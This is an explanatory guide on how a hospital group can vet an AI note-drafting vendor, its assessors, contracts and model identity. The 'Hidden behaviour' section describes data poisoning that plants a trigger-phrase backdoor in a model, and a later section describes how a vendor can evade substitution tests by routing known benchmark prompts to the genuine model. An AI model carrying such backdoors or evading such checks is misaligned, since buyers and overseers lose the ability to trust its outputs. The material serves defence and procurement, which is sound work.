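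The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may help European buyers, because developers that sign it agree to independent outside evaluations where they can find qualified assessors. When Brundage and colleagues were writing, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. A buyer can ask whether its model's developer has signed, who carried out the evaluation, and how much of the results the developer will share.

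### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Assessors of AI developers get most of their funding from charitable grants and from the developers they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding "brittle and unsustainable". Many assessors are small, so losing one large client could threaten their survival.

A developer can put pressure on an assessor by means other than money. The developer takes part voluntarily and usually negotiates a confidential contract that covers timing, scope and publication. An assessor that embarrasses the developer may not get early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when audit firms competed for contracts from the companies they examined and some gave approval without real scrutiny.

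Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections against conflicts of interest. Payment should never depend on the findings, and assessors should disclose their financial ties and avoid selling consulting services to the companies they audit. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait before working on an audit. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit. This rule is awkward because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for developers and own their shares. Under the proposal, such people could contribute to an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but could not lead it.

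Under these measures, the developer still pays for the review. Insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or business customers in high-stakes fields could pay instead. Insurers are attractive candidates because they lose money if an assessment understates the risk, and customers have a similar interest. No hospital would pay $300,000 to examine its vendor's supplier, but a hundred hospitals might split the cost at $3,000 each. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work and recommend research before choosing one.

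Some US proposals would have governments license the assessors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the best-known version, in which the state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organisations", private bodies that compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that legislators and civil servants are badly placed to write detailed rules because they understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it. The Institute for Law & AI objects to developers choosing and paying their verifiers. If verifiers compete for developers' business, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke the licences of verifiers that become too lenient.

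Supporters of licensing disagree about how to prevent this. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a non-profit organisation that has drafted model legislation on the idea, compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic with a third called GAAIA. Fathom considers OpenAI's the weakest because developers would hire their own auditors, without a licensing system to enforce the auditors' financial independence. OpenAI would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, set the audit method, while the other two proposals would have it set the safety outcomes a developer must achieve. Fathom prefers outcomes because they define what level of safety is sufficient.

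The difference would affect what a buyer could learn from a certificate. Under OpenAI's proposal, a certificate could show that an auditor had measured a risk in the approved way, but the buyer would still have to decide whether the result was acceptable. Under the others, it would show that the developer had met a public standard of safety, though that standard might have nothing to do with medical notes. Fathom considers it an open question whether verification should cover only catastrophic risks or also harm to individuals and their property.

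### New York City's hiring-tool audits

In 2021, New York City passed a law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. These audits cover products in ordinary use, so they address a problem closer to the buyer's than audits of frontier developers do. An employer might buy software that scores applicants, for example, without having trained the model or knowing how it weighs a career break.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says the law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. An employer whose software falls outside an audit law's definition has no need to hire an auditor, so a narrow definition limits the law however good the auditors are.

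CDT uses the law to illustrate a broader warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. It could also protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company facing complaints about a hiring tool could point to an audit it had passed, even if the audit never examined the behaviour people were complaining about.

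This is a warning about poor design, and CDT doesn't conclude that outside assessment is useless. It describes very different proposals under the same name, from audits of simple tools with one clear purpose to government approval of complex models before release. Some would create a single testing body, and others would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. A buyer can't treat the resulting reports as interchangeable.

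An employer considering a hiring tool should check what its audit covered before relying on it. A missing audit may mean only that the law doesn't apply to the tool. An existing audit may have tested the tool on other employers' applicants, or for only one form of discrimination. The employer's own recruiters and lawyers have to find out what hasn't been tested, then test it or limit the tool's use.

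### Tests by governments

Governments can test models without relying on fees from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and is much larger than the non-profit assessors. CAISI has substantially fewer resources. Government testers may also have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a private company couldn't obtain.

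They choose their subjects according to national priorities, however, and rarely publish much, though the British institute releases a fair amount about its methods and findings. In July 2025 eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint exercise to test AI agents. None of their work is likely to cover a particular vendor's note-taking product.

In June 2026, US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a process for testing AI models before release. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the deadline was 1 August, and the order gives the director of the National Security Agency a role in setting the threshold above which a model becomes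 a "covered frontier model".

A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the arrangement includes protections for confidential information and intellectual property, and that the government may also select "trusted partners" for early access. The arrangement is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

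By the standard of effective challenge, the process is strong on expertise, at least in cybersecurity. Its independence is mixed because the testers depend on developers for access, though not for income. The government is also not a neutral observer of the industry, since the White House begins the order by promising not to stifle innovation and praising faster adoption of AI. The process is weak on standing because the order gives the testers no power to stop a release. Hatheway argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public should demand independent testing that doesn't rely solely on companies' assurances. A voluntary scheme can produce such tests, but only for developers that choose to take part.

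A buyer will learn little from the process directly. The threshold is classified, and in August Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details remained confidential. If a developer says that the government tested its model, the hospital group may reasonably infer that people with relevant expertise had a chance to find serious cyber risks, but it can't tell what they found or whether the developer fixed it. The "covered" label means that a model has advanced cyber capabilities, not that the government has approved it. A developer that never mentions government testing may have declined to take part, or its model may have been too weak to qualify.

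The hospital group's security staff may want to know about government testing when they assess the developer. The testing shouldn't shorten the review of the assistant, because the tests under the order cover only cyber capabilities.

### Vetting the assessor

A buyer that relies on an assessor has to decide whether the assessor can be trusted, and there is no reliable register to consult. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where one speaker pointed to the lack of clear frameworks showing which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. The area of expertise matters as much as general trustworthiness, because a team that is excellent at finding security flaws may have no idea what a hospital discharge summary should contain.

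Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. They want lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Until such arrangements exist, a buyer has to question assessors itself. The table turns some of the paper's recommendations into questions.

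| Question for the assessor | Answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|
| Who paid you, and how much of your income do they provide? | One client provides a large share; rules in other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees |
| Do the people leading the work own shares in the company? | Yes, or the assessor won't say |
| Who on your team knows this kind of work? | Nobody who has done it |
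| Which version did you test, and with which safeguards on? | The name of a product, without a version or settings |
| What did you accept on the company's word? | Nothing, after a three-week review |
| Could the company change your report? | Yes, beyond correcting factual errors |
| What would make your conclusions out of date? | No conditions and no expiry date |

A security test can still be useful when the developer paid for it. If the assessor lists the version tested, the methods and the failures it found, the hospital group can use those findings. The group should be more careful with general reassurance from the same source, such as a statement that the model is safe for healthcare.

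Sometimes the assessor can't answer a question because the developer or vendor refused to share the information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields. The hospital group can do the same with its vendor. If the vendor won't let the assessor see how the assistant handles failed transcriptions, the reviewers should assume that it handles them badly and make any approval conditional on evidence that it doesn't.

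## What do reviewers check about the vendor?

Reviewers check whether the vendor can stay in business, what it does with the buyer's data, which other companies it depends on, how it protects its systems and what it will promise in a contract. They can't learn these things by testing the model. The hospital group could score a thousand of the assistant's drafts and still not know whether the vendor keeps the recordings. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists 25 questions for any vendor, in addition to its 69 about AI. Reviewers also need a way to decide how far to trust the vendor's answers.

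### Ranking the evidence

Suppose the vendor claims that it deletes every recording after 30 days. The hospital group could rely on any of five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example for the deletion claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's word | An answer on a questionnaire | The person answering guessed |
| Documents | A retention policy and a diagram of where recordings go | Engineers never built what the policy describes |
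| Attestation | An auditor's report on a sample of deletions | The sample missed a storage system, or the auditor did poor work |
| Independent test | An outside assessor searches the vendor's storage for old recordings | The vendor chose which storage the assessor could search |
| Buyer's own test | Staff record a made-up consultation and ask for it back after 31 days | Copies survive in backups or with a subcontractor |

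Evidence lower in the table is generally stronger because the vendor has less control over it. The buyer's own test is best only for things the buyer can observe, such as whether a draft includes the patient's allergies. Hospital staff can't see into the vendor's backups, so an assessor's search would be better evidence of deletion. No evidence can show what the vendor will do next year, so the buyer also needs a contract.

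### The company, its owners and its location

The quality of the assistant's notes would not show whether its vendor was about to go bankrupt. Reviewers therefore ask for audited accounts and proof of insurance, and find out how long the vendor could operate on its cash. If a start-up refuses to share its accounts, the hospital group could pay monthly instead of three years in advance, to lose less if the company fails.

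The Council recommends contacting the vendor's existing healthcare customers, who can describe the quality of its support, which its financial accounts don't show, and check its claims about performance. Reviewers should choose some of these customers themselves, since a vendor will naturally suggest its happiest ones.

Reviewers check ownership because a new owner can change prices, staff and data practices. Company registers and a list of major shareholders show who controls the vendor now, and a contract can require notice of a sale. The Council's questions also cover where the vendor stores data and whether any processing happens offshore. Governments can sometimes demand data stored outside their borders. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, American authorities can order a US company to hand over data it controls even if it stores the data abroad, so a European hospital needs to know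 who owns its vendor as well as where the servers are.

### Use of the buyer's data for training

A vendor that truthfully says it doesn't train models on patient recordings may still use doctors' corrections to improve its assistant. These corrections are valuable because each pairs a faulty draft with a better version. The Council's sample contract addresses this by forbidding the vendor to "train, retrain, fine-tune, validate, or improve" any model with the buyer's data without written consent.

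Vendors may also want to use de-identified data, from which they have removed names and other identifying details. The Council advises buyers to ask how the vendor removed these details and who checked the result, and to prohibit attempts to re-identify patients.

Reviewers usually can't tell from a model whose data it was trained on. Even if testers can't get it to repeat a patient's words, the vendor may still have used them in training. Reviewers therefore have to rely on contracts, data-flow documents and audits. Keeping data out of a model is also much easier than removing it later. The Council's sample terms require the vendor to dispose of models trained on patient information when the contract ends, which a vendor with hundreds of other customers would be very reluctant to do.

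### Weak and strong answers

The table applies three of the Council's questions to the note-drafting assistant, with invented answers. The second question refers to a business associate agreement, a contract that the US health privacy law HIPAA requires before a vendor handles identifiable patient information for a hospital.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use patient information to train the AI model? | "We take privacy seriously and never sell your data." | "No. Doctors' corrections stay in your account. Our contract with the developer also bars training, and we have attached the clause." |
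| Do you have a business associate agreement with every company whose language model you use? | "All our partners comply with HIPAA." | "Yes. We signed one with the developer before sending it any patient data. Here is the date, and a diagram of what it receives." |
| What happens if an outside AI service fails? | "Our uptime is excellent." | "Recordings wait in a queue and doctors use a template. In March we rehearsed switching to a second model. It took four hours, and here is the report." |

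The strong answers are still unverified until someone reads the attachments, but they are better because a reviewer can prove them wrong. A strong answer can also reveal a new problem. If the vendor can switch to a second model during an outage, the hospital group needs to test drafts from that model too. Otherwise, doctors could receive notes from software that nobody has reviewed.

### Suppliers behind the vendor

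Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to large AI companies, suffered a data breach through a supplier's software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that attackers got in through LiteLLM, which connects companies' programs to many different language models. Mercor confirmed that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. A customer could have examined Mercor's products closely and still learned little about this risk.

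The hospital group should ask for a list of every company that receives its recordings, transcripts or notes, including the developer and the cloud provider. It should also ask about software such as LiteLLM that handles the data in transit. The Council wants the vendor to hold these suppliers to the same security and privacy duties it has, tell the buyer when they change, and let the buyer reject particular suppliers. Reviewers can check this in the signed agreements and the vendor's records of vetting its suppliers. Testing the assistant can show that it returns the correct text, but not how many companies handled the data.

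### Security and past incidents

Red teaming might show that a spoken command can hijack the assistant, but it wouldn't show that a former employee of the vendor can still open the transcripts. Reviewers look for encryption, a second proof of identity at login, records of who opened which files, and a recent penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. They need the test's date and scope, and proof that the vendor fixed the weaknesses they found. The Council also asks whether vendors hide or restrict sensitive text in their logs. Otherwise, a support engineer investigating a fault in the assistant might read a psychiatric consultation.

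The Council counts break-ins, model failures, episodes of bias and recalls as incidents. Reviewers can ask the vendor for its analysis of each incident and compare it with public records and customers' accounts. A frank account of a failure, with the date of the fix, is better evidence of competence than a report of no incidents, because a vendor that reports none may have few customers or be bad at noticing problems.

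The Council's sample documents differ on how quickly a vendor must report new incidents. The commercial contract gives the vendor two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others, while the sample terms for a business associate agreement suggest two days for AI-related breaches of patient information. A hospital that copies both should state which deadline applies.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

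Vendors often respond to security questions by sending a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a service company's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and claims that its controls meet set criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on that claim. Every report covers security, and the company can add any of four other categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

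In a Type I report, an auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A clean Type II report is therefore reasonable evidence that, for instance, the vendor removed departing employees' access during that period. The auditor checks samples, so even a good auditor can miss failures.

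A SOC 2 report doesn't measure how often the assistant omits an allergy. Reviewers should check that the report covers the assistant and not another product, and what has changed since the audit period ended. The auditor may have excluded the developer and the cloud provider, in which case the report will list them as "carved out". The report will also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of doctors who leave. If the hospital group doesn't operate these controls, the auditor's opinion is of little help.

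ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. A certificate means that a certification body audited the company's AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with lighter audits in between. Reviewers should ask for the scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company chose and its reasons for leaving others out. They should also check that a recognised accreditation body oversees the certifier.

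The certificate doesn't establish that any product is accurate or safe. The assistant's vendor could follow an orderly process, decide that omitting something from 4% of notes is acceptable, record its reasons and keep its certificate.

### The allegations against Delve

Attestations also depend on honest audits. Delve, a start-up, sells software that automates much of the work of obtaining attestations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and the security standard ISO 27001, and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, a former client who writes as DeepDelver, also alleged that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that its customers had never put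 in place.

Delve's founders deny the allegations. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), they called the posts a smear campaign based on invented claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They also say, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, that someone bought Delve's services under false pretences and took internal data. The allegations were unproven when The Tech reported on them in April. By then Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which one founder called "parting ways". A lawsuit over the Mercor breach also names Delve as a defendant, along with Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, whose compliance Delve had certified.

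Buyers can take precautions without deciding who is right. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises companies to interpret SOC 2 reports, not just collect them.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an accounting firm breaches professional standards if it doesn't design its work around each client's risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A large hospital group, which may already hold dozens of vendors' reports, could compare two from the same audit firm and look for matching findings about companies that do very different work. Some standard wording is normal, so a match is a reason to question the auditor, not proof of fraud.

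### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software produced seriously incorrect or misleading output) of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general investigated and called the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A settlement between the company and the attorney general was announced on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

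Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if the company asks. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported the rate accurately, so the settlement left the true rate unresolved.

A hospital could hardly have checked the claim on its own. To be 95% confident that severe errors occurred in no more than one in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of reading. A trial of 300 summaries without a severe error would show only that the rate was probably below 1%.

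The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Pieces counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. If the company instead counted individual statements, and each summary contained 20, the same rate would mean about 1,080 errors. Before comparing vendors' figures, reviewers should ask what counts as an error, what the vendor divided the number of errors by, who judged the outputs and which version they judged.

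### The developer's safety policies

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

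The scores measure written commitments against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is a demanding standard for a young industry. The standard comes from an earlier framework that some of the same researchers, at SaferAI, helped to write. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they looked for commitments without judging their quality, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

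An outsider can still learn useful things from the policies. Most of the 12 developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a customer can't tell whether they have kept those promises. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

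The hospital group should read the current framework, since the ratings date from December 2025, and compare it with the previous version. It can look for a named person with authority to stop a release, measurable thresholds and reasons for any changes. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though what counts as a violation is unclear, and vague commitments are harder to violate. The frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons, so the hospital group will learn little about missing allergies from even an excellent one. It is mainly useful for showing how the developer makes and enforces promises about safety.

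### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A buyer may exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to how well its models work. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. US law provides this label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. The department and Anthropic were in dispute over terms of use, because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

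The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not restrict military operations. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views and misusing a law meant to address sabotage. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, so a defence contractor should check the current position before relying on either.

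A buyer has good reason to reject a supplier whose terms forbid something the buyer needs to do, but calling that supplier a security risk is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For the hospital group, the designation does not affect the quality of draft notes. It might still matter if the group treats military patients under a defence contract, or if the vendor depends on Claude and also sells to the Pentagon. Reviewers should ask whether the vendor could move to another model and how long that would take.

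### Contract rights

A contract can give the hospital group rights over things it can't inspect before buying. The Council supplies sample wording and leaves most of the figures open to negotiation.

| Right | Sample term | What the hospital group should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspection of systems and data handling on 30 days' notice | The right may stop at the vendor and not reach its suppliers |
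| Notice of changes | Details of planned updates 30 days ahead | The developer may give the vendor less notice than that |
| Refusal of updates | Trial in a test environment, then a right to delay or reject | The vendor can't keep a model that its developer has withdrawn |
| Performance | Accuracy of at least an agreed percentage, and 99.9% uptime | The figure means little unless the contract defines how to measure it |
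| Exit | Data back within 30 days in a usable format, and up to 40 hours of help | A replacement may take longer than 30 days to install |

The right to refuse updates is weaker than it looks because the vendor rents its model from the developer. Before relying on this right, the hospital group should ask to see how much notice the developer gives the vendor and how long it keeps old versions available. The group may also need its own technical checks to detect unannounced changes.

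One clause in the sample wording could work against a hospital because it makes performance benchmarks and security assessments confidential. If the clause covered the hospital group's own test results, the group couldn't warn another hospital that the assistant omits allergies, even though the Council tells buyers to consult existing customers. Lawyers should add an exception for sharing safety findings with other healthcare organisations.

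The sample limit on the vendor's liability also needs attention. It lifts the cap for data breaches, privacy violations, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but not for patient injuries caused by ordinary carelessness. The Council's own commentary warns against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm. If a badly tested update led to a wrong dose, the cap could leave the hospital group paying most of the claim.

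A small hospital is unlikely to get every contract term it wants. In the contract for the assistant, the ban on training with the hospital's data should be among the last terms the hospital gives up. It can delay a bad update or change vendors later, but it can't retrieve its patients' consultations from a model that other customers already use.

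## How can a buyer tell which model it is getting, and when it changes?

A buyer that downloads a model can check its files, but a buyer that uses a model through an interface can only compare the model's answers with those from a source it trusts. In both cases, the reviewers approved the model they tested, so the buyer also needs to notice when that model is replaced.

### Checking a downloaded model

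Suppose the hospital group's IT staff want to build their own note-drafting tool from an open-weight model. Anyone can upload files to a public model library under a famous name, so staff should find the developer's official page by following the link from the developer's own website. Libraries also hold many versions modified by other people, which may be useful but need their own review.

After downloading a model, staff calculate each file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different string. If the hash matches the one the developer published, staff have the file the developer described. The match proves little if an intruder controlled the download page, because the intruder could have replaced both the file and the hash.

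A digital signature protects against that. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, provided nobody has stolen the key. It doesn't show that the model behaves well, since a developer could sign a model that regularly invents allergies. If the developer doesn't sign its weights, staff have to rely on the official page and the hash.

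Staff should scan a model's files before opening them. Some older formats for weights, notably those based on Python's "pickle" format, can contain instructions that a computer runs as soon as it loads the file. A malicious file could steal passwords this way. Staff should prefer the newer safetensors format, which holds only numbers and descriptions of them. Scanners can miss unfamiliar malicious instructions, so a clean scan lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Some models also come with their own program code, which a programmer should read before anyone runs it.

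A lawyer then reads the licence to establish what the group may do with the model. Some licences restrict commercial use, use in particular fields, or use by very large companies. If a volunteer has modified a developer's model, the developer's terms may still apply, even if the volunteer's page offers more generous ones.

Finally, staff record what they have installed in an AI bill of materials, which the Health Sector Coordinating Council also advises buyers to request from vendors. The list should give the model's architecture, what is known of its training data, the exact version and hash of each file, any adapter, and the software that runs the model and its settings. If someone later finds a flaw in one component, staff can check the list to see whether they use that component. Whoever writes the list can make mistakes, so staff should compare it with the installed files from time to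 time.

### Hidden behaviour

A model can pass all these checks and still contain behaviour that its own developer doesn't know about. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the text a model learns from. A few hundred documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when it met a particular phrase, and larger models trained on far more text needed about the same number. This hidden behaviour was simple and harmless, and the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is uncertain whether the result extends to those or to more complicated behaviour.

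Reading the developer's documents is unlikely to reveal poisoning. Even if a developer released its training text, a few hundred planted pages would be very hard to find in it. Ordinary testing doesn't reliably reveal poisoning either, because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and a tester would have to guess the trigger. Even if the hospital group checks a thousand notes and finds them all good, a trigger could still corrupt the next one. The group can reduce the possible damage by restricting what the tool may do, for instance by not letting it change prescriptions.

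### Comparing a service with a trusted reference

Many vendors host open-weight models and charge for access. A vendor may run a quantised version, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money. It may substitute a smaller model, or run the right one with the wrong settings. The buyer sees the same model name in every case.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family, such as Gemma, but correctly stated their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A one-line instruction often made one company's model claim to be another's. Comparing answers word for word fails too. Over 100 prompts, the researchers never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies of the same models, even with deliberate randomness switched off.

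Statistical tests allow for this variation by comparing many answers. The buyer chooses some prompts, such as 25 invented consultation transcripts, and runs each one perhaps ten times on the service and ten times on a trusted reference, using the same settings. For an open-weight model, the reference is the published weights running on a machine the buyer trusts. For a closed-weight model supplied by a reseller, it is the developer's interface.

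Call the reference's distribution of answers P and the service's Q. The test starts from the hypothesis that P = Q and asks whether the answers are too different for that to be believable. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two of the service's answers to it, and E means the average over such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. A simple version counts the positions where both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word).

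If the two sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source do. If all pairs match in 12 positions on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the reference's answers still match each other in 12 positions, but the service's answers match each other in 14 and the reference's in only 9, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8.

Chance alone can produce a small gap, so the buyer needs to know how large a gap to expect from chance. To estimate this, a program pools the answers to each prompt, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, often 5%, the buyer concludes that the service differs from the reference. A higher p-value means only that this test found no difference.

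### What these tests have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this method for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They first tried it on models they had altered, mainly by quantising them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%.

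They then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for using one model. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but he did the work at Stanford and the team shared no results with the companies before publication.

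Prompts about coding and general conversation exposed more differences than requests to continue Wikipedia articles, so the hospital group should test with transcripts like its own. The size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on coding problems, so the group shouldn't assume that a different service is worse. *DiFR* (2025), a later study, also warns that harmless formatting choices can make a service look different.

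The test is much weaker against a vendor that is trying to cheat. Cai and colleagues found that when a vendor sent just 20% of requests to a quantised model, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest vendor. With some smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the vendor quantised everything, far below Gao and colleagues' median. Benchmarks did no better. For example, one Llama model scored 78.2% on a well-known knowledge benchmark and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A vendor can also recognise famous benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so buyers have good reason to keep their test prompts private.

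Cai and colleagues consider a trusted execution environment the strongest protection. This is a sealed area of a processor that can provide proof of which software and weights it is running. In their trial, using one reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. However, the vendor has to agree to offer it, and the buyer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

More recent audits have looked at resellers. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by asking for numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge, where models differ in what they recall. It flagged 7 of 28 unofficial reseller endpoints, mostly ones selling expensive Claude models. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions without wrongly flagging a genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing such a test doesn't certify that a vendor is serving the right model. The hospital group should ask its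 vendor whether it buys access from the developer or an authorised cloud company, and ask to see the contract or invoices.

A service with a good average can also be bad occasionally. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured both the average and the most extreme differences on seven services offering DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to scores on a set of science questions. But services with larger extremes did worse on long computer tasks as the model had more work to do, perhaps because a longer task is more likely to run into a period of bad service. Seven services are too few to settle this, but it is still sensible to spread test prompts over several days and include busy hours.

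### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

Developers can help by publishing tests for other companies' copies of their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, reported in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance varied between vendors. Its verifier focuses on tool calls, in which a model's output triggers an action in other software, such as fetching a medication list. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the vendor's copy calls tools in response to the same prompts and whether the calls follow the required format.

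A failed check doesn't prove that the vendor swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports on an engineer who ran the verifier on Moonshot's genuine weights, using the open-source program vLLM. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, but the engineer's copy produced only 218. Most of the failures came from the way the software laid out the conversation for the model. For instance, it left out the marker that signals the model's turn to answer. After Moonshot corrected the layout file that comes with the model, valid calls rose to about 1,000.

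Even then, the model sometimes called tools it had not been given. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. A hospital that downloads genuine weights may therefore get worse results than the developer advertises. It should record the version of the layout file in its bill of materials, because a change to that file can matter as much as a change to the weights.

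Moonshot has since released a broader verifier, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It checks that a vendor enforces the correct settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which few hospitals could spare. Moonshot plans to publish vendors' results, which buyers could consult instead, but it also sells access to Kimi in competition with the vendors it grades.

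### Detecting changes over time

A buyer can check whether a service has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities from different times. In trials on small models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At one commercial service's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test Gao and colleagues developed.

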